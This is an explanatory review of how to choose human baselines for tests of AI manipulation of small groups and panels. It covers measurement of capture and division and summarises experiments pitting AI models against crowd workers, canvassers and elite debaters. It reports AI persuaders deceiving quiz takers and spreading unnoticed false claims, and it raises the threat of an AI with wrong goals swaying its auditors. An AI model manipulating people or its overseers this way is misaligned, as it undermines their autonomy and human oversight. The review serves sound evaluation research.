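# Skilled human manipulators as baselines for tests of AI group manipulation

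## What a group-manipulation test measures and who it can be compared with

A group-manipulation test is an experiment in which an AI system tries to change what a small group of people decides. Researchers give the system a goal, such as getting the group to approve a plan or setting its members against each other, let it talk to the group, and then observe what the group does. If the system achieves its goal with 30 groups out of 100, that result is hard to interpret by itself, because any talkative stranger might have done as well, or those groups might have made the same decision anyway.

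So the researchers need a human baseline, meaning the results of people who attempt the same task as the AI. Persuasion research commonly uses ordinary online workers, who get a short briefing and a modest fee. But a test could also compare the AI with skilled people, such as expert persuaders, negotiators, or confederates (people who work for the experimenters and pose as ordinary group members). The question is whether tests of AI on groups should take their baseline from skilled people, and what the comparison would then reveal about the danger that AI adds.

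### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or misleading a person's reasoning. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind blog post (King, 2026), illustrates the difference with two AI models that give health advice. One supplies facts that help a person choose well, and the other uses fear to push the person into a harmful choice. The study behind that post, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options. It treats deception as the kind of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief.

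Manipulation is hard to define in a way that covers every real case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to reason Tonya out of her plan. Irving could exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will reject her, or gaslight her into doubting her own judgement. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but no single definition covers them comfortably. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. If manipulation has to be hidden, gaslighting counts but nagging does not, because people notice nagging. AI researchers have not agreed on a definition either, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks.

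Most experiments avoid the dispute by counting changed minds, however the change came about. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have produced some of the change, and they count manipulative tactics separately. A test that counts only changed minds measures persuasion, even if it is called a manipulation test. Persuasion and manipulation are even harder to tell apart in panels. Irving has to tell Tonya what her friends will think, whereas a manipulator in a group can get the other members to show their disapproval on the spot, and that disapproval may be sincere.

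### Why anyone tests this on groups

A panel is a small group of people who discuss a question and give a joint or pooled judgement. Juries and many scientific advisory bodies are panels. Groups of people also judge AI systems. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to evaluating their models with teams that combine technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, which covers attempts to manipulate "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" (*Safety & Security Chapter*, online copy by the Future of Life Institute).

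Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI system with the wrong goals could sway the people who audit it. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that in many accounts of how humans lose control of an AI system, or how a model's internal parameters leak out of a company, some person has to do something for the system. Influence over people is therefore a step in many other dangerous scenarios.

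Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a reason to expect several judges to do better than one. If each judge is right 70% of the time and the judges err independently, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time, and larger panels do better still. This gain depends heavily on independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything that affects several judges at once, such as a misleading witness or a shared method, tends to make them wrong together.

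A persuasive speaker is an influence of this kind. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes a model in which each voter has some chance of following an opinion leader. Very large groups still get the right answer almost every time, but only if that chance is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the probability that a voter is right when left alone. For judges who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 29%. If a manipulator argues for the wrong answer and wins over each of the five judges half the time, whatever that judge would otherwise have concluded, each judge is right 35% of the time and the majority only 24%. The panel does worse than a single judge under the same pressure because majority voting amplifies whichever way most members lean.

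### Capture and division

A manipulator can defeat a panel by capture or division. Capture means moving the panel's verdict to the one the manipulator wants. Division means increasing disagreement among the panel's members or preventing a verdict. In a hypothetical panel, five judges each rate a proposal from 0 (reject) to 100 (approve). The standard deviation in the table measures how far their ratings typically lie from the mean.

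| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Average gap between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 7.9 | 10 |
| After capture | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 40 | 7.9 | 10 |
| After division | 20, 30, 60, 90, 100 | 60 | 35.4 | 44 |

One-to-one persuasion studies usually report the average change in opinion. On that measure, capture has an effect of 20 points and division has an effect of zero, because the judges' movements in opposite directions cancel out. But division moved four of the five judges by 25 or 30 points each. Regardless of direction, the average judge moved 22 points under division, slightly more than the 20 points under capture.

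So a panel test has to measure spread as well. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical work on how opinions form and spread, recommends the average gap between two people because it works for any kind of opinion, even a written one, as long as the distance between two opinions can be given a number. Public opinion researchers more often use either the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, or a bimodality coefficient, which tests whether opinions form two clumps. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) criticises both. Variance can fall when most people would say a split had got worse. If the divided panel moves to 25, 25, 60, 95, 95, for example, it has formed two blocs, but the standard deviation falls from 35.4 to 35.0. The bimodality coefficient is close to useless for a group this small. By the formula in that paper, it goes from 0.16 at the start to 0.17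 after the panel divides. For five judges the standard deviation is a decent guide, provided the researchers also record whether the panel reached a verdict.

Whether the manipulator changes the outcome depends on the voting rule. If any rating above 50 counts as a vote to approve, the divided panel still approves by three to two under majority rule, so the outcome has not changed. If the vote must be unanimous, the panel is hung.

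A test that measures only agreement can also miss changes in what a group chooses. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI facilitators guided groups through allocating money to charities. The facilitators shifted the groups' choices on particular charities, while overall agreement stayed about the same.

### What makes a comparison fair

A control condition is the comparison in which nobody tries to persuade, or in which participants only read fixed material. Researchers need one because opinions shift for many reasons, including simply thinking about a topic for ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control participants chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject, so that everyone had a conversation but only some people had a persuasive one. For panels, the control has to include group discussion, since members sway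 each other even with no manipulator present. Some kinds of influence can only be detected by comparison with a control. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that AI members shifted what groups settled on just by taking part, and that an outsider might not be able to tell the result from an agreement reached without AI.

Random assignment uses chance to place participants with the AI, with a human persuader or in the control condition. If participants chose for themselves, people who already trust AI might pick the AI, and the researchers could not separate its skill from its audience's openness. With enough participants, random assignment evens out such differences, including those nobody thought to measure. Gausen calls randomised trials with real people the gold standard for measuring influence. Cheaper tests with simulated users are more common, but they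 mostly measure what the model writes, and the same argument can work on one reader and fail on another. In a panel test, the researchers should assign whole panels rather than individual members, because the results from people who have argued with each other are not independent.

A confidence interval is a range that shows how much chance might have affected a result. In the Hackenburg experiments, ordinary online workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points more on the 0–100 scale than the neutral chat did, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 6.1. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. Experiments with panels produce wide intervals because each panel yields only one verdict. Suppose an AI captures 30 panels out of 100 and a human captures 25 out of another 100. The difference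 is 5 percentage points, but its interval runs from roughly −7 to +17, so the AI could be better, worse or the same. With five members per panel, that experiment would have used 1,000 people.

### From no influence to coached experts

The possible comparisons range roughly from no influence at all to people whom the researchers have helped to do their best. The top of this range approximates a human ceiling, the best that skilled, prepared and motivated people can do on the task. Hackenburg and colleagues covered most of the range in one series of experiments, and the figures for human persuaders below are theirs.

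| Comparison | What participants meet | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | A conversation on another subject | Neutral chat with an AI |
| Fixed reading material | The same text for everyone, with no replies | Information cards in Akbulut and colleagues |
| Lay persuaders | Ordinary people, usually online workers | 132 people on £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth and no preparation |
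| Paid and selected lay persuaders | The best of a large pool, with real money at stake | 87 people from the top tenth or so of a 1,154-person tournament, on £24 an hour, with 3 hours of practice and a top prize of £1,000 |
| Professionals | People who persuade for a living | 19 canvassers on £140 an hour, with a week's notice and the same top prize |
| Coached experts | People of proven skill who have studied their own results | 43 elite debaters on £30 an hour, with about 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice and 8 hours of coaching |

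The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They first took part without coaching, after about 8 hours of paid research, and they chose the issues by vote. During the coaching that followed, they could talk to the AI they had faced, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

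The table orders the groups by how much effort the researchers put into the human baseline, but a group does not necessarily persuade better than the one above it. Talent, pay, notice, practice and feedback all vary between rows, often several at once, so a gap between lay persuaders and coached experts would not show which of these mattered. The canvassers, for example, had by far the highest hourly rate but no paid preparation. The reading cards that Akbulut and colleagues used favoured one side, so they were somewhat persuasive themselves. Comparing an AI conversation with these cards measures what the conversation adds to one-sided reading, but comparing it with a neutral chat would not.

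Many studies use no human comparison, including four of the seven experiments on AI influence that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates. Researchers in other fields who do recruit people disagree about whom to pick. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same conditions as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research, uses a deliberately weak submission as its lower comparison and experts as its upper one. The 24 experts each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

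These choices change what a result seems to show. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, warns that badly prepared humans produce an artificially low baseline, which can make a model look riskier than it is. The same reasoning applies to tests of persuasion and to estimates of uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the best alternative available without it.

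Almost everything in the table comes from text conversations between one persuader and one other person. The recruitment methods carry over to panels easily enough, but the skills might not. A debater who does well one-to-one may struggle when a second panel member rebuts every claim, and someone good at forming alliances could look mediocre with only one person to persuade. An expert for a panel test would ideally have a track record with groups.

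Scripted confederates should be kept separate from this ladder because experimenters train them to behave the same way in every session, so that any difference between groups comes from what the experimenters varied. In the classic conformity studies, for example, the planted members all gave the same wrong answer. A good confederate sticks to the script even when a joke, a concession or a change of subject would obviously win the group over, whereas an expert persuader would use that opportunity. Even a highly trained confederate's performance is therefore little evidence of the most a person could achieve, unless the experimenters drop the script and pay for results.

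## One-to-one experiments against ordinary people

When researchers first compared chatbots with human persuaders in live conversation, they nearly always recruited the humans from Prolific or a similar website, where people do surveys and other short tasks for pay. They probably did this mostly for convenience. A live persuasion experiment needs hundreds of people to persuade, many of them online at the same moment, and the easiest way to find persuaders is to draw them from the same group. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) matched people with whoever else was waiting in the queue, so each person in a human-against-human debate was both persuader and target.

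Lay persuaders also suited the study because Salvi and colleagues wanted a rough model of how people argue on sites like Facebook and Reddit. But this makes the result a poor basis for deciding whether AI manipulates better than a skilled person.

Two later experiments also used crowd workers but gave them a financial incentive to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered bonuses to the most successful persuaders. (The paper is also cited under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, the first author of an earlier version.) In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) paid persuaders for each success in a game about choosing between policies.

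| | Human persuaders | Pay | Help or preparation | Position argued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Other participants, US adults on Prolific | $3.15 flat, for about 16 minutes | None, and only one debate each | Assigned at random | GPT-4 ahead when it had personal data, otherwise no clear difference |
| Liu and colleagues | 354 US adults on Prolific | £5 for about 29 minutes, plus £10 for the 50 most persuasive | Correct answers supplied, no web search or AI | Assigned at random for each question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead, DeepSeek v3 clearly ahead only when deceiving |
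| Moore and colleagues | Prolific workers | $15 an hour, plus $1 per success | Facts about the policies on screen | Assigned | o3 ahead with human targets, behind in one version with a computer target |

All the AI models in the table are old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the newest model, o3, from April 2025, so the results provide little evidence about what current systems can do. They are still useful for seeing how much the outcomes depend on the humans.

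### Debates with GPT-4

Each debate in the Salvi experiment lasted ten minutes, with four for opening, three for rebuttal and three for conclusions. Participants rated a proposition such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?" from 1 to 5 before learning which side to argue, and rated it again after the debate. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in two of the four conditions the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Each condition had 150 debates, and 900 people took part in total.

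GPT-4 with personal data did best. People who debated it had 81% higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view than people who debated an ordinary human (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, with an interval from −16% to +77%, so it might have been slightly worse than a human or a good deal better. Humans did no better with the data than without it.

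Salvi and colleagues also express the main result as a percentage: GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This percentage compares pairs of people who started with the same opinion, one of whom debated GPT-4 and the other a human. It is the share of pairs in which the person who debated GPT-4 ended up closer to their opponent's side, leaving out ties, which are common on a five-point scale. If half of all pairs tied, GPT-4 would come out ahead in 32 pairs out of 100 and behind in 18. The 64.4% is calculated from the odds figure, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. The same calculation for GPT-4 without personal data gives 55%, with an interval from 46% to 64%.

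The experiment can't establish that personalisation helped, because the direct comparison between GPT-4 with the personal data and GPT-4 without it falls just short of statistical significance. The original article concluded that the data made the difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error.

The human opponents were also bad at persuading people. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that, on average, people who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data moved 0.14 points towards its side. The movement away probably happened because participants wrote out their own arguments before reading anyone else's, and so may have persuaded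 themselves. Nobody in the experiment had a neutral conversation, so there is no way to tell how much of this movement the opponents could have prevented. But a good part of GPT-4's lead over humans comes from avoiding it.

Chance decided who argued which side, so many people had to defend a view they did not hold, which could have made them less persuasive. Salvi and colleagues checked this by keeping only the debates in which the opponent already believed the side they argued. GPT-4's advantage with personal data did not shrink (it rose to 123%, though with a very wide interval, from 6% to 367%). Insincerity therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but lack of practice might. Each worker could debate only once, a rule that was meant to keep skill levels even but also kept anyone from improving. People with access to personal data had to read and use it under a time limit.

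The researchers also limited GPT-4 by telling it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more than it did. The experiment therefore compares unpractised people with a restricted AI, and it is hard to say which would have gained more from better conditions.

### A quiz with bonuses for persuaders

Liu and colleagues measured persuasion by whether people got quiz questions right. They gave 888 people ten questions with two possible answers each, and paid bonuses for accuracy. Some took the quiz alone, and the rest chatted about each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The persuaders knew which answer was right, except on questions about future events, where they saw the recent trend instead. Quiz takers knew only that the advice might not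 be helpful and might come from an AI.

| Share of correct answers | Alone | With a human persuader | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader pushed the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader pushed the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

When the persuaders were deceiving people, Claude lowered quiz accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans lowered it by about 8. This half of the quiz measured manipulation as well as persuasion, because the persuaders were deliberately creating false beliefs.

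Liu and colleagues mainly measured how often quiz takers gave the answer that the persuader wanted. They did so 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders, a gap of 7.6 points with an interval from 4.7 to 10.6. The gap was 10.3 points for deception and 3.5 for honest persuasion. Honest persuaders had little to do on many questions because most people already knew the answers. After Liu and colleagues dropped the questions that over 90% of people got right alone, the gap for honest persuasion was 2.7 points and could have been due to chance.

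A follow-up experiment tested DeepSeek v3 on 374 new quiz takers, while another 185 took the quiz alone. It included no new human persuaders, so DeepSeek could only be compared with those from the earlier experiment. On the question types that both experiments shared, DeepSeek beat the humans at deception (34.7% against 28.2%) but not clearly at honest persuasion or overall. This evidence is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

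The AI's advantage faded over successive questions, which is the most important finding for panels. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans on the first question and lost roughly one point per question, leaving it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders' performance held steady throughout.

Most of Claude's decline came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, and presumably concluded that it was unreliable. Their compliance with Claude then fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. When a human persuader failed in this way, compliance barely changed. Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's writing style was responsible, since both models' rhetoric was more repetitive and emphatic than the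 humans'. A lower tolerance for mistakes by machines doesn't seem to explain the difference, because about half the people with a human persuader thought it was an AI, and their compliance did not decline either.

A panel would meet the same persuader repeatedly in one sitting. If one member catches the AI in a false claim, that member can tell the others, and the AI might lose its lead much faster than it did with isolated quiz takers. Or the members it has already convinced might persuade the doubter. A quiz with one listener can't show which would happen.

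### A game that ordinary people can win

In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, a persuader had to get a target to choose the persuader's preferred policy proposal out of three by deciding which facts to reveal. The target kept its original choice if the persuader revealed nothing, and switched to another proposal the persuader didn't want if the persuader revealed everything. To win reliably, the persuader had to learn what the target knew and cared about, then reveal only the facts that would lead it to the preferred proposal.

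The first target was a computer program that answered questions honestly and changed its position only when the facts justified it. When persuaders could learn the program's knowledge and values only by asking, people succeeded 29% of the time and o3 only 6%, which is no better than revealing facts at random. People also asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts. When the same information was on the screen, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%.

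When human targets replaced the program, o3's weakness mostly stopped mattering. Even when it had to find out what the target wanted, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders. That experiment was small, and this lead could have been chance. o3's advantage was statistically clear only when persuaders could see the target's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuaded people through means such as rhetoric, rather than by working out what they knew and wanted.

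So the same kind of crowd worker can look much better or much worse than an AI, depending on the task. This matters for panels, where members usually want different things and a manipulator has to find out who wants what. Scattering facts is also riskier in a group, because everyone hears them and a fact that wins over one member may put off another. The good one-to-one scores o3 got with people might overstate how well an AI with this weakness would do in a panel of careful listeners. Newer models may not have the weakness.

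### How much the bonuses were worth

Liu and colleagues argue that beating people who have money at stake is stronger evidence of an AI's ability than beating people who don't. That is true, but the money was small. Fifty bonuses of £10 among 354 persuaders average about £1.41 per person. In Moore and colleagues' role-play experiment, the average persuader earned an extra $0.55.

The transcripts do not suggest that the human persuaders were performing at their best. In the quiz, they wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. One person, assigned to steer a quiz taker to the correct answer about Australia's neighbours, wrote only "new Zealand sounds better" and, when asked how confident they were, "very". Some were more inventive, including one who claimed that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier*, which the boat builder had named after his favourite breed of dog.

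None of these three experiments randomly assigned persuaders to high or low pay, so they can't show how incentives affect a lay baseline. The closest evidence is a comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tournament winners shifted opinion by 7.2 points and ordinary crowd workers by 4.7. The groups differed in practice and talent as well as pay, but people from the same website can evidently do about 50% better than the usual baseline. Someone who has never learned to persuade won't learn in half an hour for a £10 bonus, so a bonus can only correct a lack of effort.

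### A pooled difference of almost zero

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and humans from 7 studies, with 17,422 participants. It found practically no difference in persuasiveness on average, which looks surprising given the findings above.

The meta-analysis used Hedges' *g* to compare results measured on different scales. Hedges' *g* is the AI's average minus the humans' average, divided by the standard deviation within the groups and shrunk very slightly to correct for small samples. In the quiz, for example, Claude led by 7.6 points and quiz takers' compliance rates had a standard deviation of about 19.8, so *g* is about 0.38. Hölbling and colleagues treated that outcome as a yes-or-no proportion, which gives a smaller number. Their pooled *g* was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048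 to 0.093), which would be less than half a point on the quiz's scale.

An average near zero can mean that AI and humans are always about equal, or that AI beats weak humans and loses to strong ones. Suppose AI beats crowd workers by 0.20 in six comparisons and loses to professionals by 0.16 in six others. With equal weights, the pooled *g* is 0.02, which is close to neither group's result.

The results varied between comparisons, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The confidence interval doesn't show this because it describes only uncertainty about the average. A rough calculation from the published interval and sample sizes puts the standard deviation of the true differences at about 0.1. On that estimate, another similar experiment could have a true difference anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.25.

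It is unclear whether the strength of the human persuaders explains the variation. The pooled studies used different kinds of people. The debates and the quiz used crowd workers, while a test of vaccination messages compared GPT-3 with a public health authority. The professionals lost that test, at least in readers' ratings of the messages, so the idea that AI beats weak persuaders and loses to strong ones doesn't fit every case. Hölbling and colleagues could not test this idea because they recorded the AI model, the topic, the format and several other features of each study, but not the human persuaders' skill, pay or preparation.

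The comparisons also differed in format and model. Seven of the 12 used a single written message rather than a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already dated in 2025. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, topic and format together, AI did considerably better in conversations than with single messages. They warn against relying on this finding because the analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results. The pooled figure is best read as a summary of early experiments with old models and assorted opponents, and it is poor evidence that AI and skilled humans are equally persuasive.

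### What beating a stranger establishes

In live conversation, these early models matched or beat an unpractised stranger. A comparison with lay persuaders is especially informative when the AI loses. A model that has had a fair chance to do its best and still can't outdo someone who types 14 words per question is unlikely to be the most dangerous persuader a panel will ever meet.

A win is much less informative, because an AI that beats ordinary people could be better than anyone alive or far worse than a decent salesperson. People who wanted to control a panel's verdict would look for someone better than a random crowd worker and let that person prepare.

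A lay baseline would still be useful in a panel test, because it would show whether an AI has more influence than an ordinary member arguing for their own views. It would require new experiments, since none of the strangers described here had to keep an argument going while other people interrupted, took sides or changed the subject. For a tougher one-to-one comparison, Salvi and colleagues suggested competitive debaters and people who work in political campaigns or public communication.

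## One-to-one experiments against expert persuaders

Researchers have since tested AI against both groups. The largest test is a series of four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and set six AI models against 295 human persuaders. The experiments include 18,978 conversations in which persuaders tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, filing their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

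AI beat every group of people, including one with four world champion debaters in it. The implications for panels depend on why the AI won and whether the humans had a fair chance.

### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

The first three experiments measured attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors.

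The first experiment used three groups of humans, including unprepared crowd workers and the winners of a three-week tournament for crowd workers held before the experiment. Tournament entrants held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 people. After each of the four rounds, the researchers estimated how far each worker had shifted people's opinions and let the best continue. Workers learned only whether they had advanced. The winners had four days' notice before they faced the AI.

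The third group was the elite debaters. There were 56 of them at this stage, including the four world champions and 11 continental champions, and they had competed for almost nine years on average. They had three weeks' notice and around five practice conversations, but got no feedback on how persuasive they had been in practice. The debaters chose the issues, and every other group had to use them.

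The tournament winners and the debaters could earn a bonus on every conversation, on top of the prizes for the best performers. The bonus was £15 multiplied by the ratio of the persuader's effect to the AI's, so a persuader who matched the AI would have earned £15 per conversation. The tournament winners averaged about £8 and the debaters about £8.50.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching. The third used the canvassers, who came from a British fundraising firm. Half of them had held at least 10,000 such conversations in their careers, but they had not practised on the platform and received no bonus per conversation.

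| Persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) or 6.0 (4.6 to 7.4) |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

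The uncoached debaters have two entries because Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the data in two ways. One statistical model estimates a single average AI effect across all three attitude experiments, about 12.9 points, which is 4.6 more than the debaters' 8.3. The other estimates a separate AI effect for each experiment and compares the debaters only with the AI they competed against. That AI did better than the overall average, so the gap grows to 6.0 points. The larger figure is probably fairer, because it compares people randomly assigned to a debater or an AI within the same experiment.

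The choice of model also affects how useful coaching looks. The 4.1 for coached debaters comes from the second model, so the matching figure for debaters before coaching is 6.0, not 4.6. The gap was therefore about a third smaller after coaching. But the debaters improved by only 1.0 point in a direct comparison (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so their improvement could be chance. The rest of the narrowing came from the AI, which did slightly worse in the second experiment.

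### Looking for a star

Because a group average can hide one exceptional persuader, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, since the returning debaters have one from before coaching and one from after. None exceeded the AI's average effect of 13.9 points in those experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

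The result is weaker than it sounds because each persuader held few conversations. Uncoached debaters averaged about 18 conversations each and random laypeople about eight, so a person's raw average depends largely on luck. The statistical model therefore pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, and does so more strongly when there are fewer data. The model estimated no true differences among the uncoached debaters. The researchers did not believe that the true spread was zero, so they substituted 0.7 points, the standard deviation they had estimated across all the groups.

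They also repeated the analysis without the pull. Three of the 318 estimates were then statistically significantly higher than the AI's, whereas chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. So there is no sign of an exceptional debater, but the experiment would have had trouble detecting one. If the results of individual conversations had a standard deviation of 20 points, 18 conversations would give a debater's true effect only to within about 9 points either way, which is more than the whole gap between the debaters and the AI.

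AI's lead was steadier across topics and audiences. It appeared on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of 49 participant subgroups. It was smaller among people who already leaned towards the persuader's side (3.7 points, against 8.7 among those who leaned away) and a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 against 7.0). Members of an expert panel would mostly know the issue well, so AI's lead over a skilled human might shrink somewhat with them, though even the most knowledgeable participants here were members of the public, not specialists.

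### What happened when AI had to type like a person

The AI models wrote 294 words per message on average and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a slowed-down AI to the second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each message and had to write about as much as a debater.

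The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and *M* is the model's own average so far. With *E* at 51 words, a model that had averaged 60 words halfway through would get a target of (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words for the rest. The slowed AI averaged 55 words per message.

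Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the slowed AI by 4.2 points, about the same as its lead over the coached debaters.

So the AI's advantage over the best-prepared humans came from its greater output. Hackenburg and colleagues think it was more persuasive because it made more factual claims. Using an automated system to extract and check claims, they counted about 37 per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings fit this account. Slowing the AI down cut its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something by almost 12 points each, while its scores for being enjoyable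 and understanding fell by only 6 or 7.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed AI made roughly 12 claims but did no better than the coached debaters. Either each of the debaters' claims had more effect, or something else that varies with length and speed also mattered. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the limits changed the number of words, the pace and the number of claims together. When the researchers analysed claims and words together, the number of claims was the better predictor, but they hadn't randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims.

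False claims worked about as well as true ones. The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also didn't notice that they were being misled, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied. Some of the measured effect therefore came from misleading people, which is manipulation if the persuader means to do it.

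For panels, the tie between AI and the debaters under the speed limit may be the most important result in the series. In a one-to-one chat, the persuader gets half the turns and the reader has nobody else to attend to. A panel has limited time, and a chair who gives everyone equal space, or software that caps message length, would remove much of AI's advantage over the debaters. In an open group chat, AI could write more than all the other members combined, but they might stop reading it.

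A spoken panel would help the humans in a different way, by letting them communicate faster. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including time spent thinking and reading, while people speak at roughly 150. A skilled person who can talk might therefore make several times as many claims, so a gap measured in typed debates may not hold in spoken ones.

### Asking for real money

People can report a new opinion on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment asked for donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants took part once, in a text conversation of about ten minutes with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral subject. They could then donate any part of a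 £1 bonus.

Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6) and Claude by 21.3 (16.6 to 26.0). Each point is one penny, so these are increases of about 7p and 21p per person. Most of the difference between Claude and the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who donated anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and Claude's donors gave about 13p more each.

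Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. These included helping people plan when and how to give, getting them to agree to small requests before larger ones, and explaining what a donation would achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such uniform ratings are hard to interpret, because someone who has just given money may remember the whole conversation favourably.

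The weakness of this experiment is its small stakes. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may decide differently about fractions of a pound than about real donations. AppcoUK's own donors gave far more, about £36.50 each on average. A canvasser who is good at getting a reluctant person to give £36 may not be especially good at getting 60p instead of 50p from someone who received the money a few minutes earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the stakes were low and suggest testing larger gifts and votes next.

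### What was left after ten months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments answered the same questions 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
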